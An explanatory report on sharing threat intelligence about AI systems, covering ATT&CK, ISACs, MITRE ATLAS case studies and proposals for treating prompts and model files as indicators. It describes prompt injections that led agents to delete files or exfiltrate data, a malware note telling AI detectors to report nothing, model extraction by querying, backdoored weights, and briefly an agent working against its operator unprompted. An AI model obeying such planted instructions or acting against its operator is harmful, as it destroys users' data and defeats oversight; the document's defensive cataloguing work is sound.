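# Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports about AI systems: MITRE ATLAS, ISACs and newer exchanges

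## How organizations share information about cyberattacks

Cyber threat information sharing means telling other organizations about attacks on one's own computers so that they can stop similar attacks. Since the late 1990s, defenders have built a common vocabulary, a public catalogue of attack methods called ATT&CK, standard file formats, and member bodies called ISACs, most of which serve a single industry. Governments, companies and researchers are now trying to do the same for AI systems. Much of what they propose adapts the older tools. One ordinary attack is enough to show how those tools work.

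### One attack, two insurers

Suppose a clerk at an insurer called Alder gets an email about a revised claim form and opens the attachment. The attachment exploits a flaw in the program Alder uses to read documents and installs malicious software (malware). The malware connects to a server the attacker controls, receives instructions, and copies customer files out of Alder's network over the next two weeks. Alder's security team then notices the unusual traffic, finds the malware and removes it.

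By then the attacker has moved on to Birch, a rival insurer of similar size. If Alder keeps quiet, a clerk at Birch could open the same attachment and the attacker could steal files for perhaps two weeks, as happened at Alder. If Alder shares the email's subject line, a digital fingerprint of the attachment and the server's address, Birch's mail filter can block the email, and its firewall can cut the connection if a copy gets through. Birch can also search last month's logs for that address to check whether the attacker has already got in.

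The aim of sharing information about cyberattacks is for one organization's detection "to become another's prevention", a phrase Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) credit to the security specialist Tony Sager. Their *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, describes several invented cases. In one, a company posts a sample of malware to its industry's forum, and another member with better analysts takes it apart and shares the results with everyone, including the company that posted it. In another, a large retailer loses millions of card numbers and tells its customers about the theft, but tells nobody how the thieves got in. Within weeks, attackers use the same method to break into several other retailers.

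Suzanne Widup of the telecoms company Verizon reported that 75% of attacks spread from the first victim to the second within 24 hours. SecurityWeek, covering the same 2015 Verizon research, said the figure applied only to attacks with traces in common, which are the ones an analyst can recognize as related. The figure is more than a decade old, but it suggests that if Alder spends two weeks on legal review of a warning, other organizations will often be attacked before they receive it.

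### What the words mean

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In this example, it is the bug in Alder's document reader. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, manages a public list of such flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw on the list has a number, so two security teams can be sure they mean the same one.

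An incident is something that happened, such as everything at Alder from the clerk's click to the clean-up. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose Birch's clerk also opens the attachment, but the malware fails to install because Birch updated its document reader the week before. Birch has lost nothing, and it now has the same email and attachment as Alder.

An indicator is a trace that others can search for. Johnson and colleagues define it as a technical artifact or observable that suggests an attack is imminent, is under way, or may already have succeeded. The email's subject line, the server's address and the attachment's hash are all indicators. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a completely different one.

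A tactic is the aim of one step in an attack, and a technique is the way the attacker achieves it. In the attack on Alder, one tactic was to gain a first foothold inside Alder, and the technique was to email a malicious document. The procedure is the exact way the attacker did this, including the document, wording and order of steps used. Security professionals refer to tactics, techniques and procedures together as "TTPs".

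Johnson and colleagues reserve the term "threat intelligence" for threat information that someone has aggregated, analysed or enriched until it can support a decision. A server's address alone does not qualify. An analyst might add that the address belongs to a group that has attacked four insurers since March, always through the claims department and always to get customer files. Birch's managers could use that intelligence to decide what to spend money on.

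### Why indicators go stale and techniques last

If Alder's warning reaches Birch three months late, some of it will be worthless and some will be as useful as ever. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post whose scheme defenders still use, ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. Hashes are at the bottom, because changing a single unused bit in a file produces a new one. Attackers can also change internet addresses whenever they like. Domain names take slightly more effort, because the attacker has to register and pay for a new one, then wait up to a day or two for it to be visible across the internet. Higher up are the quirks of an attacker's software, such as a misplaced space in the label it sends to websites. Once defenders start blocking on that, the attacker has to work out what gave the software away and fix it. Replacing a whole tool requires research, development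 and training. At the top are TTPs, because an attacker who can no longer use them must learn a new way of working or give up.

*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a document of the internet standards body IETF, keeps the same order but takes the defender's point of view, ranking indicators by how fragile they are. It adds that the less fragile indicators are also less precise. A hash identifies exactly one file and almost never raises a false alarm. "A stranger emailed our claims department an attachment" will describe attacks for as long as criminals send email, but it also describes most of Birch's legitimate business.

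*Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) examines how long an organization should monitor threat indicators, using about two years of records from the security centre of a company with more than 300,000 employees. The company had about 14 million indicators. Only 5,789 of them, roughly one in 2,400, appeared in its own systems, on an average of 2.72 days each. Monitoring the rest creates work, because stale indicators set off false alarms that someone has to investigate. Under the study's cost model, the company should not monitor any indicators if missing a sighting costs less than 2,152 times as much as monitoring one indicator for one day. To catch every sighting, it would have had to monitor each indicator for 724 days, but 38 days would have caught 90% of the sightings of email indicators.

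The same records complicate the pyramid a little, because hashes, supposedly the most fragile indicators, stayed relevant for longer than internet addresses did. Presumably, this is because old copies of a file keep circulating with the same hash, even though an attacker can produce a new file in seconds, while an address may soon belong to somebody harmless. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes how owners clean up their hijacked machines and attackers move to other machines or change their approach. The researchers responded with a score that falls as an indicator ages, which they built into MISP, a free platform for exchanging indicators.

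Indicators can also arrive late. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked what 16 intelligence providers published about six critical vulnerabilities from 2023. For a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending files, the first indicators appeared thirty days after the flaw went onto the CVE list on June 3. That first batch contained 44% of the 149 addresses the providers eventually published, and five days later they had published 98%. For the other five flaws, the wait was between two and twelve days. Even two days looks slow compared with Verizon's 24 hours, though the study covers only six flaws and doesn't name the providers.

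Fragile indicators are still useful, as Paine and colleagues argue at some length. Attackers do not always change the details that give them away, even when they could. Indicators are also inexpensive enough for a small firm with no analysts of its own, and defenders can use them to search old logs. British officials and industry investigators once compiled a set of indicators for APT33, a hacking group that the industry judges to be state-sponsored. The set contained only nine hashes and subject lines, five addresses and seven domain names, but defenders could search for and block these effectively.

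### ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques

Techniques are easy to share only if everyone uses the same names for them. Otherwise, Alder would write "malicious attachment" where Birch would write "spearphishing", and nobody could count how often the technique was used. MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 to solve this problem within one of its research projects, which was testing how well sensors could detect intruders already inside a Windows network.

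MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the "why" of an attack, a technique as the "how", a sub-technique as a more specific technique, and a procedure as what somebody actually did. Once inside Alder, the attacker wants passwords, a tactic that ATT&CK calls credential access. The technique is dumping stored credentials, and a sub-technique is dumping them from one place where Windows keeps them, such as the LSA Secrets. An example of a procedure is using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into a particular Windows process and read passwords out of its memory. A single procedure can involve several techniques, as this one does.

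ATT&CK is laid out as a table in which each column is a tactic, with its techniques listed underneath. F5's *What Is MITRE ATT&CK®?* compares the columns to separate organization charts, since the rows have no meaning. The current release, version 20, came out on October 13, 2026. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 count 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the section on company networks. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) notes that a technique can appear under more than one tactic, because the same action can serve different purposes.

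Every technique has a number. T1190, for instance, is Exploit Public-Facing Application, which means breaking in through a flaw in a program that faces the internet. An attack through the MOVEit flaw counts as T1190, and still would if the attacker had used different software from a different address. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) gives this as the main advantage of techniques, since they stay the same when the tools change. A defender who knew to watch for T1190 could do so during the thirty days when there was no list of addresses.

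MITRE builds the catalogue mainly from published intelligence and incident reports, so it may miss methods that victims keep to themselves. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* reports that existing detection rules cover only a fraction of the listed techniques. MITRE also revises its categories. Its *Updates* for April 2026 split one long-standing tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so anyone comparing reports from before and after that date needs to match the old labels to the new ones. The October release added techniques that involve AI, but MITRE lists attacks on AI systems in a companion catalogue, MITRE ATLAS.

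Shared names help people, but software also needs a common file format. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for recording indicators, techniques and the links between them, so Birch's systems can read what Alder's produced. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) delivers these files as a feed, so Birch's firewall can block an address without anyone retyping it.

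### Where ISACs came from

Alder still has to decide whom to tell. Describing its break-in to a competitor is awkward, and there may be two hundred insurers to call. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) collects threat information from its members, analyses it and sends the results to all of them.

The idea of a center for sharing information about cyberattacks goes back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. The Clinton Administration (1998) explained the directive in a public white paper. Banks, power grids, telephone networks and water systems had come to depend on computers and on one another, and private companies ran many of them. The President wanted the country to be able, within five years, to protect these systems from intentional acts that would seriously weaken them. The administration preferred not to regulate, so it told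 officials to "strongly encourage" owners and operators to set up their own information-sharing center, and left the design to them.

The white paper offered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model. Under this model, an ISAC would have technical experts but no power to regulate or prosecute. It would gather reports, establish what normal looks like, keep a historical library, and "sanitize" information before passing it to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. Companies could still share information directly with each other and with the government. The administration evidently did not expect encouragement to be enough, since it also ordered studies of the liability companies might take on by sharing and of the laws that stood in the way.

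The white paper described one center, but industries set up their own. The telecommunications industry already had a National Coordinating Center, which became the telecommunications ISAC in early 2000, according to the presidential advisory committee NSTAC. A year later, the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed the private sector's ability and willingness to share information with the government among the open issues.

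### What is different about an AI system

Alder's attacker needed a bug to get in, and wanted files. Suppose Alder also uses an AI model to read claims and decide which to pay. An attacker can then target what the model has learned to do. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the usual targets (network endpoints, operating systems and user credentials) with those of an AI system (its training data pipeline, its learned parameters and the inputs it receives in use). An attacker could plant false examples among the old claims used to train the model, or submit claims with small changes each time until one that looks normal to a person gets a wrong answer from the model. Neither attack requires malware on Alder's network or a stolen password.

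An AI system can also do harm by accident. Alder's model, for example, might start rejecting valid claims from a kind of customer who hardly appeared in its training data. The Clinton Administration mentioned equipment failure and human error alongside attacks, but the goal it set concerned intentional acts, and "tactics" and "techniques" describe what an attacker does. The term "AI incident" therefore has to be broader than "cyberattack" and cover both attacks on systems that contain AI and accidents involving them. Each sharing scheme defines the term differently.

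## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems such as Alder's claims model. ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE and Microsoft started it in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from CyberDefenders, a company that trains security analysts. MITRE launched the current website under the ATLAS name in June 2021.

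### How the catalogue is organized

ATLAS is laid out like ATT&CK, with a column for each tactic and its techniques listed underneath. Every entry has an ID. The tactic Resource Development (AML.TA0003) covers obtaining whatever an attack will need. One of its techniques is Obtain Capabilities (AML.T0016), which means acquiring software for the attack. Its sub-techniques include AML.T0016.000, for ready-made code that attacks AI models, such as the research library CleverHans, and Software Tools (AML.T0016.001), for ordinary programs that an attacker misuses.

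A mitigation is a security concept or a type of technology that can stop a technique from working. A case study describes one attack. It has a summary, a date, an attacker and a target, followed by a list of steps. Each step pairs a tactic with a technique and adds a sentence on what the attacker did. MITRE links these entries, so a reader can look up the techniques used in a case, or find the cases and mitigations linked to a technique.

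MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, also labels techniques by the kind of system they concern. Predictive AI classifies or forecasts, as Alder's claims model does. Generative AI produces text or images. Agentic AI, or an AI agent, uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out with tools such as email or a command line. A fourth label, Enterprise, covers techniques that involve an organization's ordinary computers and staff.

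### What comes from ATT&CK and what is new

Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, and each links back to the original. MITRE kept the names but rewrote most of the definitions around AI, so CyberDefenders' description of the tactics as reused verbatim is accurate for the names but not for most of the definitions. Persistence, for instance, means keeping a foothold "via AI artifacts or software", which an attacker might do by leaving poisoned training data behind. Defense Evasion mainly means getting past security software that uses AI.

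The other two tactics are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access means gaining some level of access to the model, from full knowledge of its internals to the use of a product that contains it. MITRE also includes access to the physical place where the model's data is collected. AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack for a particular model, for example by poisoning it, crafting inputs that will fool it, or training a copy to practise on. Some of this work happens on the attacker's own computers, where the victim has little chance of noticing it.

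In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to test them) targeted an internal model that decided on requests for cloud resources. According to CyberDefenders, the team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The team never touched the model's code. ATT&CK could describe a break-in to the network where such a model runs, but it has no entry for copying a model by querying it.

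The two catalogues no longer line up exactly. In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in ATT&CK but not in ATLAS, where it was still whole in July. The division of subject matter has also become less clear. According to MITRE's notes, ATT&CK's October 2026 release includes a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. ATT&CK seems to be the right place for it, since the target was an ordinary network. But ATLAS has a case study of LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write its commands once it is on a victim's machine. The malware, attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28, was aimed at Ukraine's security and defence sector, and no AI system was attacked. An analyst who wants to find every known attack that uses AI therefore has to search both catalogues.

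### Growth, and the turn to agents

MITRE (2021) counted 13 case studies in ATLAS at its launch. The table adds MITRE's own figures for September 2025 and CyberDefenders' for May 2026. It also includes figures for November 2025 from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, and a count from August 2026 in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* by EC-Council, which certifies security professionals.

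| Date | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 140 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 170 | 57 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 178 | 68 |

EC-Council calls all 178 "techniques", but the figure must include sub-techniques, because otherwise MITRE would have added more than 70 techniques since May. The August count, which also includes 37 mitigations, presumably describes the July release, whose newest entries date from July 31, 2026. MITRE updated ATLAS only three times in 2024 but now publishes a release every month, so the totals for December are probably a little higher.

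Most of the recent additions concern generative AI and agents. In September 2025 MITRE and the security firm Zenity added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents. One is poisoning an agent's memory, so that text the attacker planted in one conversation affects later ones. Another is getting an agent to send stolen data out through its own tools. A third is searching for passwords in the documents that a language model looks up before it answers. MITRE also renamed the older technique LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. A month later it added the tactic Lateral Movement, which means moving from one system to another inside the victim's network, and noted that agents make good targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

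Much of this work came out of Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024 with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the phase that ended in April 2026 produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.

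### What counts as evidence

MITRE (2023), a fact sheet, describes ATLAS as based on real-world attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, so a technique can be included even if no criminal has used it. Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity rating. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A technique and its sub-techniques can have different ratings. For example, acquiring public AI artifacts is rated realized, but its sub-technique of collecting public datasets is rated only demonstrated.

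Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study through the website. Organizations that want to report an incident without publishing it can use MITRE's AI Incident Sharing instead. Each case study is labelled "Incident" or "Exercise". Thirteen case studies, CS0042 to CS0054, entered the catalogue between December 2025 and March 2026, of which eight are exercises and five are incidents.

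Even the five incidents contain few examples of an attacker turning somebody's AI system against them:

- The LAMEHUG attackers used a language model as a tool against ordinary computers.
- The spies behind SesameOp, another piece of malware, did something similar. They sent it orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for software developers, where the traffic would not stand out.
- A malware prototype called Skynet contained a message telling AI malware detectors to report that they had found nothing. The message did not work on any of the models that the security firm Check Point tested.
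- In July 2025 somebody slipped instructions into an Amazon extension for a code editor, telling an AI agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the extension, but a syntax error kept the code from running.
- In September 2025 somebody was offering a connector that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark. Once it had passed 1,000 downloads a week, its publisher released a new version that sent a copy of every email to the publisher.

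CyberDefenders calls ATLAS's case studies real attacks on real systems. That description is fair only if attacks by researchers count as real. Otherwise, only the Postmark case clearly fits it.

That distinction can be small. In January 2026 a security researcher published a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices. Within eight hours, 16 strangers had downloaded it and their assistants had run the researcher's command. MITRE labels this an exercise because the researcher only used the access to warn people, but a criminal could have followed the same steps.

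The dates in the data file also show that MITRE added each of the five incidents about six to seven months after it happened. Going by Verizon's figure of 24 hours from the first victim to the second, a warning by then would have been far too late. MITRE was faster with four case studies on OpenClaw, which it entered on February 6, 2026, three days after the latest of the demonstrations they describe. But researchers had already published all four demonstrations, so MITRE did not have to wait for a victim to come forward. Soon after adding the case studies, MITRE (2026) published an investigation that mapped the attacks to ATLAS and identified the "chokepoint" techniques they relied on, which are presumably the ones most worth blocking.

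### The tax fraud, step by step

MITRE chose a fraud against a tax office in Shanghai as the case for its 2023 fact sheet. Two people set up a shell company, got into the tax system by fooling its facial recognition service, and sent invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. AVID credits the report to a security team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group. MITRE describes the sum as losses from the attack, but it isn't clear who bore them, since the invoices went to the clients and not to the tax office.

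In ATLAS the case is AML.CS0004. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists its eight steps:

| Step | Tactic | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Bought identity details and high-definition face photos on an online black market |
| 2 | Resource Development | Registered accounts in the tax system under the victims' identities |
| 3 | Resource Development | Bought customized low-end mobile phones |
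| 4 | Resource Development | Obtained customized versions of Android and a virtual camera app |
| 5 | Resource Development | Obtained software that turns a still photo into a video, with effects such as blinking |
| 6 | AI Model Access | Used the virtual camera app to present the video to the facial recognition service |
| 7 | Initial Access | Passed the face check and so entered the tax system as the victim |
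| 8 | Impact | Sent the invoices |

ATLAS also lists a technique for each step. Registering the accounts falls under Establish Accounts (AML.T0021), buying the phones under Consumer Hardware (AML.T0008.001), and obtaining the camera app under Software Tools (AML.T0016.001), the sub-technique described earlier. Step 7 falls under Evade AI Model and step 8 under Financial Harm.

### What the coding adds to a news story

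Suppose Birch lets new customers prove who they are by taking a video of themselves. If a newspaper reported that fraudsters had beaten a tax office's face scanner with doctored video, Birch would learn that its own check might be vulnerable. With the eight steps, it would also know where to look. The fraudsters fed their video to the service through an app that stood in for the phone's camera, so Birch can test whether its software detects a virtual camera or an altered version of Android, however convincing the face is. It can do less about steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, which happen out of its sight. PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware* lists no mitigations for that technique, which consists of buying a phone.

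Coding also lets Birch find similar cases. The biometrics firm iProov had its red team attack the kind of remote identity check that banks use for new customers. Mitchell (2025) reported in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that the team passed the check in a test environment, using widely available face-swap tools and a virtual camera. In PromptRiskDB's copy, this case also has a step for Evade AI Model under Initial Access and one for Financial Harm under Impact. Anyone who looks up Evade AI Model will find both cases, even though one is about tax invoices in Shanghai and the other about opening an account. Together they suggest that the method did not depend on something peculiar to the Shanghai system. But iProov's last step describes only what the team could have done, so a count of Financial Harm across ATLAS would combine a hypothetical loss with a $77 million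 fraud.

Defenders can also test their systems against ATLAS techniques. MITRE's Caldera program imitates attackers so that organizations can try out their defences, and in early 2023 MITRE released plugins that add ATLAS techniques to it. The Secure AI project has since written scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts text where a language model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. Cunningham and Dotter write that MITRE plans to publish the scripts.

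The coded case contains no indicators. It doesn't name the camera app, the phone model or the accounts, so Birch has nothing to search its logs for.

### Attacks that ATLAS covers poorly

Researchers at Cisco report that ATLAS is weak on content safety and on agent orchestration, which means arranging for several agents to pass work to one another. MITRE has dealt with part of this criticism by adding techniques for an agent's memory, configuration, credentials and tools, and several recent case studies involve the connectors and add-ons that agents depend on. But nearly all of this concerns a single agent and the things it uses. None of the thirteen case studies discussed above describes an attack that works by having one agent mislead another. A company that runs twenty agents in a chain would have to work out for itself how an attack might spread from one agent to the next.

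Content safety is about harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon. ATLAS covers such output only when an attacker causes it. It includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It also includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users fed Tay coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to somebody who asked in good faith, none of the 16 columns fits. This limit seems reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a company that used ATLAS as its complete list of AI risks would miss many of them.

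There is a good argument for limiting ATLAS to documented attacks. People can imagine endless attacks, and a security team with a limited budget needs to know which ones work. If MITRE added speculative entries, defenders could no longer assume that a technique in the table deserved attention. But the limit also excludes real attacks that victims never disclosed. MITRE already accepts laboratory results, so the main gap is in unpublished attacks. Security companies have a reason to publish, since a striking demonstration advertises their services, and they carried out five of the eight exercises in the recent batch. A bank that has lost money to a fake face has much less reason to publish. The mix of cases in ATLAS is therefore poor evidence of which attacks are most common.

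NIST (2026) has taken a different approach in its draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, released on November 9 with a focus on agents. NIST drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, and classified attacks by learning method, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A taxonomy like this can include attacks that nobody has carried out yet. Defenders would still want ATLAS's case studies and maturity ratings for evidence that an attack has been carried out.

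### Accidents with no attacker

All 16 tactic definitions in MITRE's data file begin with the words "The adversary is", so none fits an accident such as the one in which Alder's claims model starts rejecting valid claims. Nobody gathered information about the model, gained access to it or prepared an attack. The result resembles the technique Financial Harm, but Alder could not use that code without reporting an attacker who did not exist. Financial Harm falls under Impact, which MITRE defines as an adversary trying to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy a system or its data.

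MITRE can code attacks on agents but not accidents, even when the two are otherwise almost identical. In one of the exercises, the security firm HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF file. When a user asked Anthropic's Claude, which was operating the user's computer, to work with the file, Claude ran a command that deleted everything on the machine. If another agent deleted everything because it misunderstood a request to tidy up, the owner would lose just as much, and the same precautions would have helped, such as limiting the agent's permissions or requiring a person to confirm each deletion.

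An agent might also work against its operator without being told to. The tactic definitions leave unclear whether an adversary must be human, although in the thirteen recent case studies the adversary is always a person, a group or a company. If MITRE counted AI agents as adversaries, its existing techniques, such as taking credentials from a configuration file, could describe much of what such an agent did. The catalogue would still not cover the agent that misunderstood its instructions.

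## Which facts about an AI incident other organizations can use

Birch got no indicators from the coded version of the Shanghai tax fraud. Some attacks on AI systems leave a hash or an address to search for, but analysts are still working out what an indicator would be for other attacks.

### Indicators for models and training data

In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and two colleagues at the telecoms company Orange in Poland review what threat intelligence about AI should contain. Besides the usual networks, servers and software, they cover training data, a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), its architecture, the interfaces that other programs use to query it, and the systems that run it.

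The review sorts the public sources into those on vulnerabilities, incidents and adversaries, and rates ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, as the most mature. The database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but most of its reports contain only basics such as the date, the system and who was harmed. The fields for the cause of the failure or the attacker's intent are often empty. AVID is much smaller and publicly lists 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. The review recommends only four of eleven collections of hostile prompts, based on an evaluation by the security firm HiddenLayer. Several of the others have missing or unreliable labels.

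The review suggests some new indicators, including suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and modified training scripts. Its worked examples use only familiar ones: hashes of four malicious model files, the names of the repositories that hosted them, and some internet addresses. In one set of four addresses, two had no recorded attacks, and the latest attacks from the other two dated from 2019 and 2022. Krawczyk and colleagues leave the AI-specific indicators to future research, so their paper doesn't give other organizations a way to scan for suspicious model weights.

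Familiar indicators may still cover much of what attackers do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software to sophisticated attacks on a particular model.

One more round of training changes a model file's hash, so Krawczyk and colleagues look at ways to match near copies. Malware analysts already use similarity digests such as TLSH, which are similar when the files are similar, and fuzzy hashes, which score partial matches. Deep hashing converts features of the model itself, such as patterns in its weights, into a short string of ones and zeros. Similar models should get strings that differ in only a few positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance, which a computer can calculate very quickly.

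The researchers did not test any of this on tampered models, and it may work poorly on them. Developers make many harmless models by adjusting the same few base models, so a poisoned model may look more like harmless models made from the same base than like another poisoned model.

### Prompts as indicators

With a language model, the hostile item is often a piece of text. In April 2025, Anthropic published a report on four cases of people misusing its Claude models, for instance to run social media bots. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), the security researcher Thomas Roccia complained that the report contained no addresses, no account details and, above all, no prompts. (IOCs are indicators of compromise.) Roccia had to guess the prompts and write detection rules based on those guesses.

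Roccia also proposed a name, Indicators of Prompt Compromise, and four categories: prompt manipulation, abuse of legitimate functions, suspicious patterns and abnormal outputs. The threat intelligence firm dogesec then worked out how to record such prompts in STIX, which has no object for natural language. The firm defined a new object, "ai-prompt", that holds only the prompt's text. A separate indicator holds the analyst's view of what the text is for, so analysts can revise that view without changing the recorded prompt.

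The first version of that indicator matched the prompt's exact text. In a follow-up post, dogesec explained that this fails because an attacker can reword the prompt in seconds, and because the same words may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another that has access to customer records. The new version contains a rule for NOVA, Roccia's open-source detection tool, which combines keywords, similarity of meaning and evaluation by a language model. Filigran, the company behind the threat intelligence platform OpenCTI, lists a connector that imports prompts in this form. The connector still creates an exact-match indicator for every prompt, and adds a NOVA indicator if someone has written a rule for it.

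Analysts can also describe an attack without relying on its wording. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, proposes labelling prompt injections by what the attacker wants, such as a database query or a false report that a file is safe. The scheme has seven fields:

- the innocent-looking content that carries the instruction
- how that content reaches the model
- how the attacker hides the instruction
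- how it breaks out of its context
- which safety rule it gets round or which permission it abuses
- its objective
- the route by which results get back to the attacker

Two attacks that match on these points count as the same technique even if they share no words. McHugh concedes that analysts will sometimes disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins.

McHugh proposes a STIX extension for these fields as future work. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) also recommends adding fields to STIX for prompt injection and attempts to poison a model. OASIS, the consortium that maintains STIX, has drafted a policy for approving such extensions. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a system for reporting flaws in AI products, uses a different format, JSON-LD. Its core fields are the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. These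 fields would help a vendor investigate a complaint, but Birch could not load them into a filter.

Organizations often cannot share a prompt in full, since it may contain a customer's name or account number. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a fingerprint that one Microsoft service could send to another instead. Software first replaces names, numbers and similar details with placeholders. It then converts the text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, 768 of them in one version, and keeps only the sign of each number, as a one or a zero. Finally, it flips some of these bits at random, keeping each with probability *e*^α / (*e*^α + 1), so a lower α means more noise and more privacy. At α = 2, the setting in the main tests, it flips about 92 of the 768 bits. The receiving service fingerprints its own logged prompts in the same way and looks for any that differ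 from the shared fingerprint in only a few bits (a small Hamming distance).

To test this, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o rewrite hostile prompts while keeping their aim. BinaryShield scored 0.94 on F1, which penalizes both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. SimHash, an older fingerprint that depends more on wording, scored 0.77. But the published figures imply that about one in twelve pairs of unrelated prompts counted as a match. In a log of millions of prompts, that rate would produce more false alarms than analysts could follow up.

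In a second, more realistic test, the researchers hid the rewritten prompts in a log of 100,000 entries, most of them real conversations, and searched for the closest match to each original. BinaryShield found the right one 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the full lists of numbers with no privacy protection. All the prompts were in English, and the researchers did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint.

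### Four cases compared

Before writing a report, Alder might ask whether Birch could detect the same thing, whether the report would apply to a different model, and how long it would stay useful. The answers vary widely with the kind of incident.

| Case | Can another organization detect it? | Does it apply to a different model? | How long is the information useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software package | Yes, by hash, package name or domain | Yes | Days for blocking, years for checking old machines |
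| Tampered model file | Yes if the copy is exact, otherwise with difficulty | Hidden code: yes. Altered weights: only to models built from the file | As long as copies circulate |
| Hostile prompt in a document | Sometimes, by matching its meaning | Sometimes | Wording: until the attacker changes it. Objective: much longer |
| Agent that misuses its access | Only with detailed logs | Unknown | Behaviour: perhaps until the next model. Missing control: until somebody adds it |

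PyTorch is a software library for building AI models. In late December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. PyTorch distributed a component with the same name from its own collection, but the standard installer gave PyPI priority, so people who used it to install PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux from December 25 to 30 got the malicious package. When a program loaded it, the package collected system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them off the machine.

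The PyTorch team learned of the malicious package on the afternoon of December 30 and published a warning by the next day (PyTorch, 2022). The warning included the malicious file's hash, the domain that received the data, and a command for checking whether a machine had the file. Any organization could use all three, whatever model it was building, because the attack was on the developer's computer. The team also renamed its component and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

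After that there was little left to block, but the hash was still useful for finding old installations whose login keys someone might have stolen. According to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims had no way to check this, so they would have been wise to replace the keys anyway.

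**The tampered model.** Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. If Birch has the hash of such a file, it can look for copies, whatever the model was trained to do. An attacker can also alter the weights so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. Further training changes the hash but may not remove the trigger.

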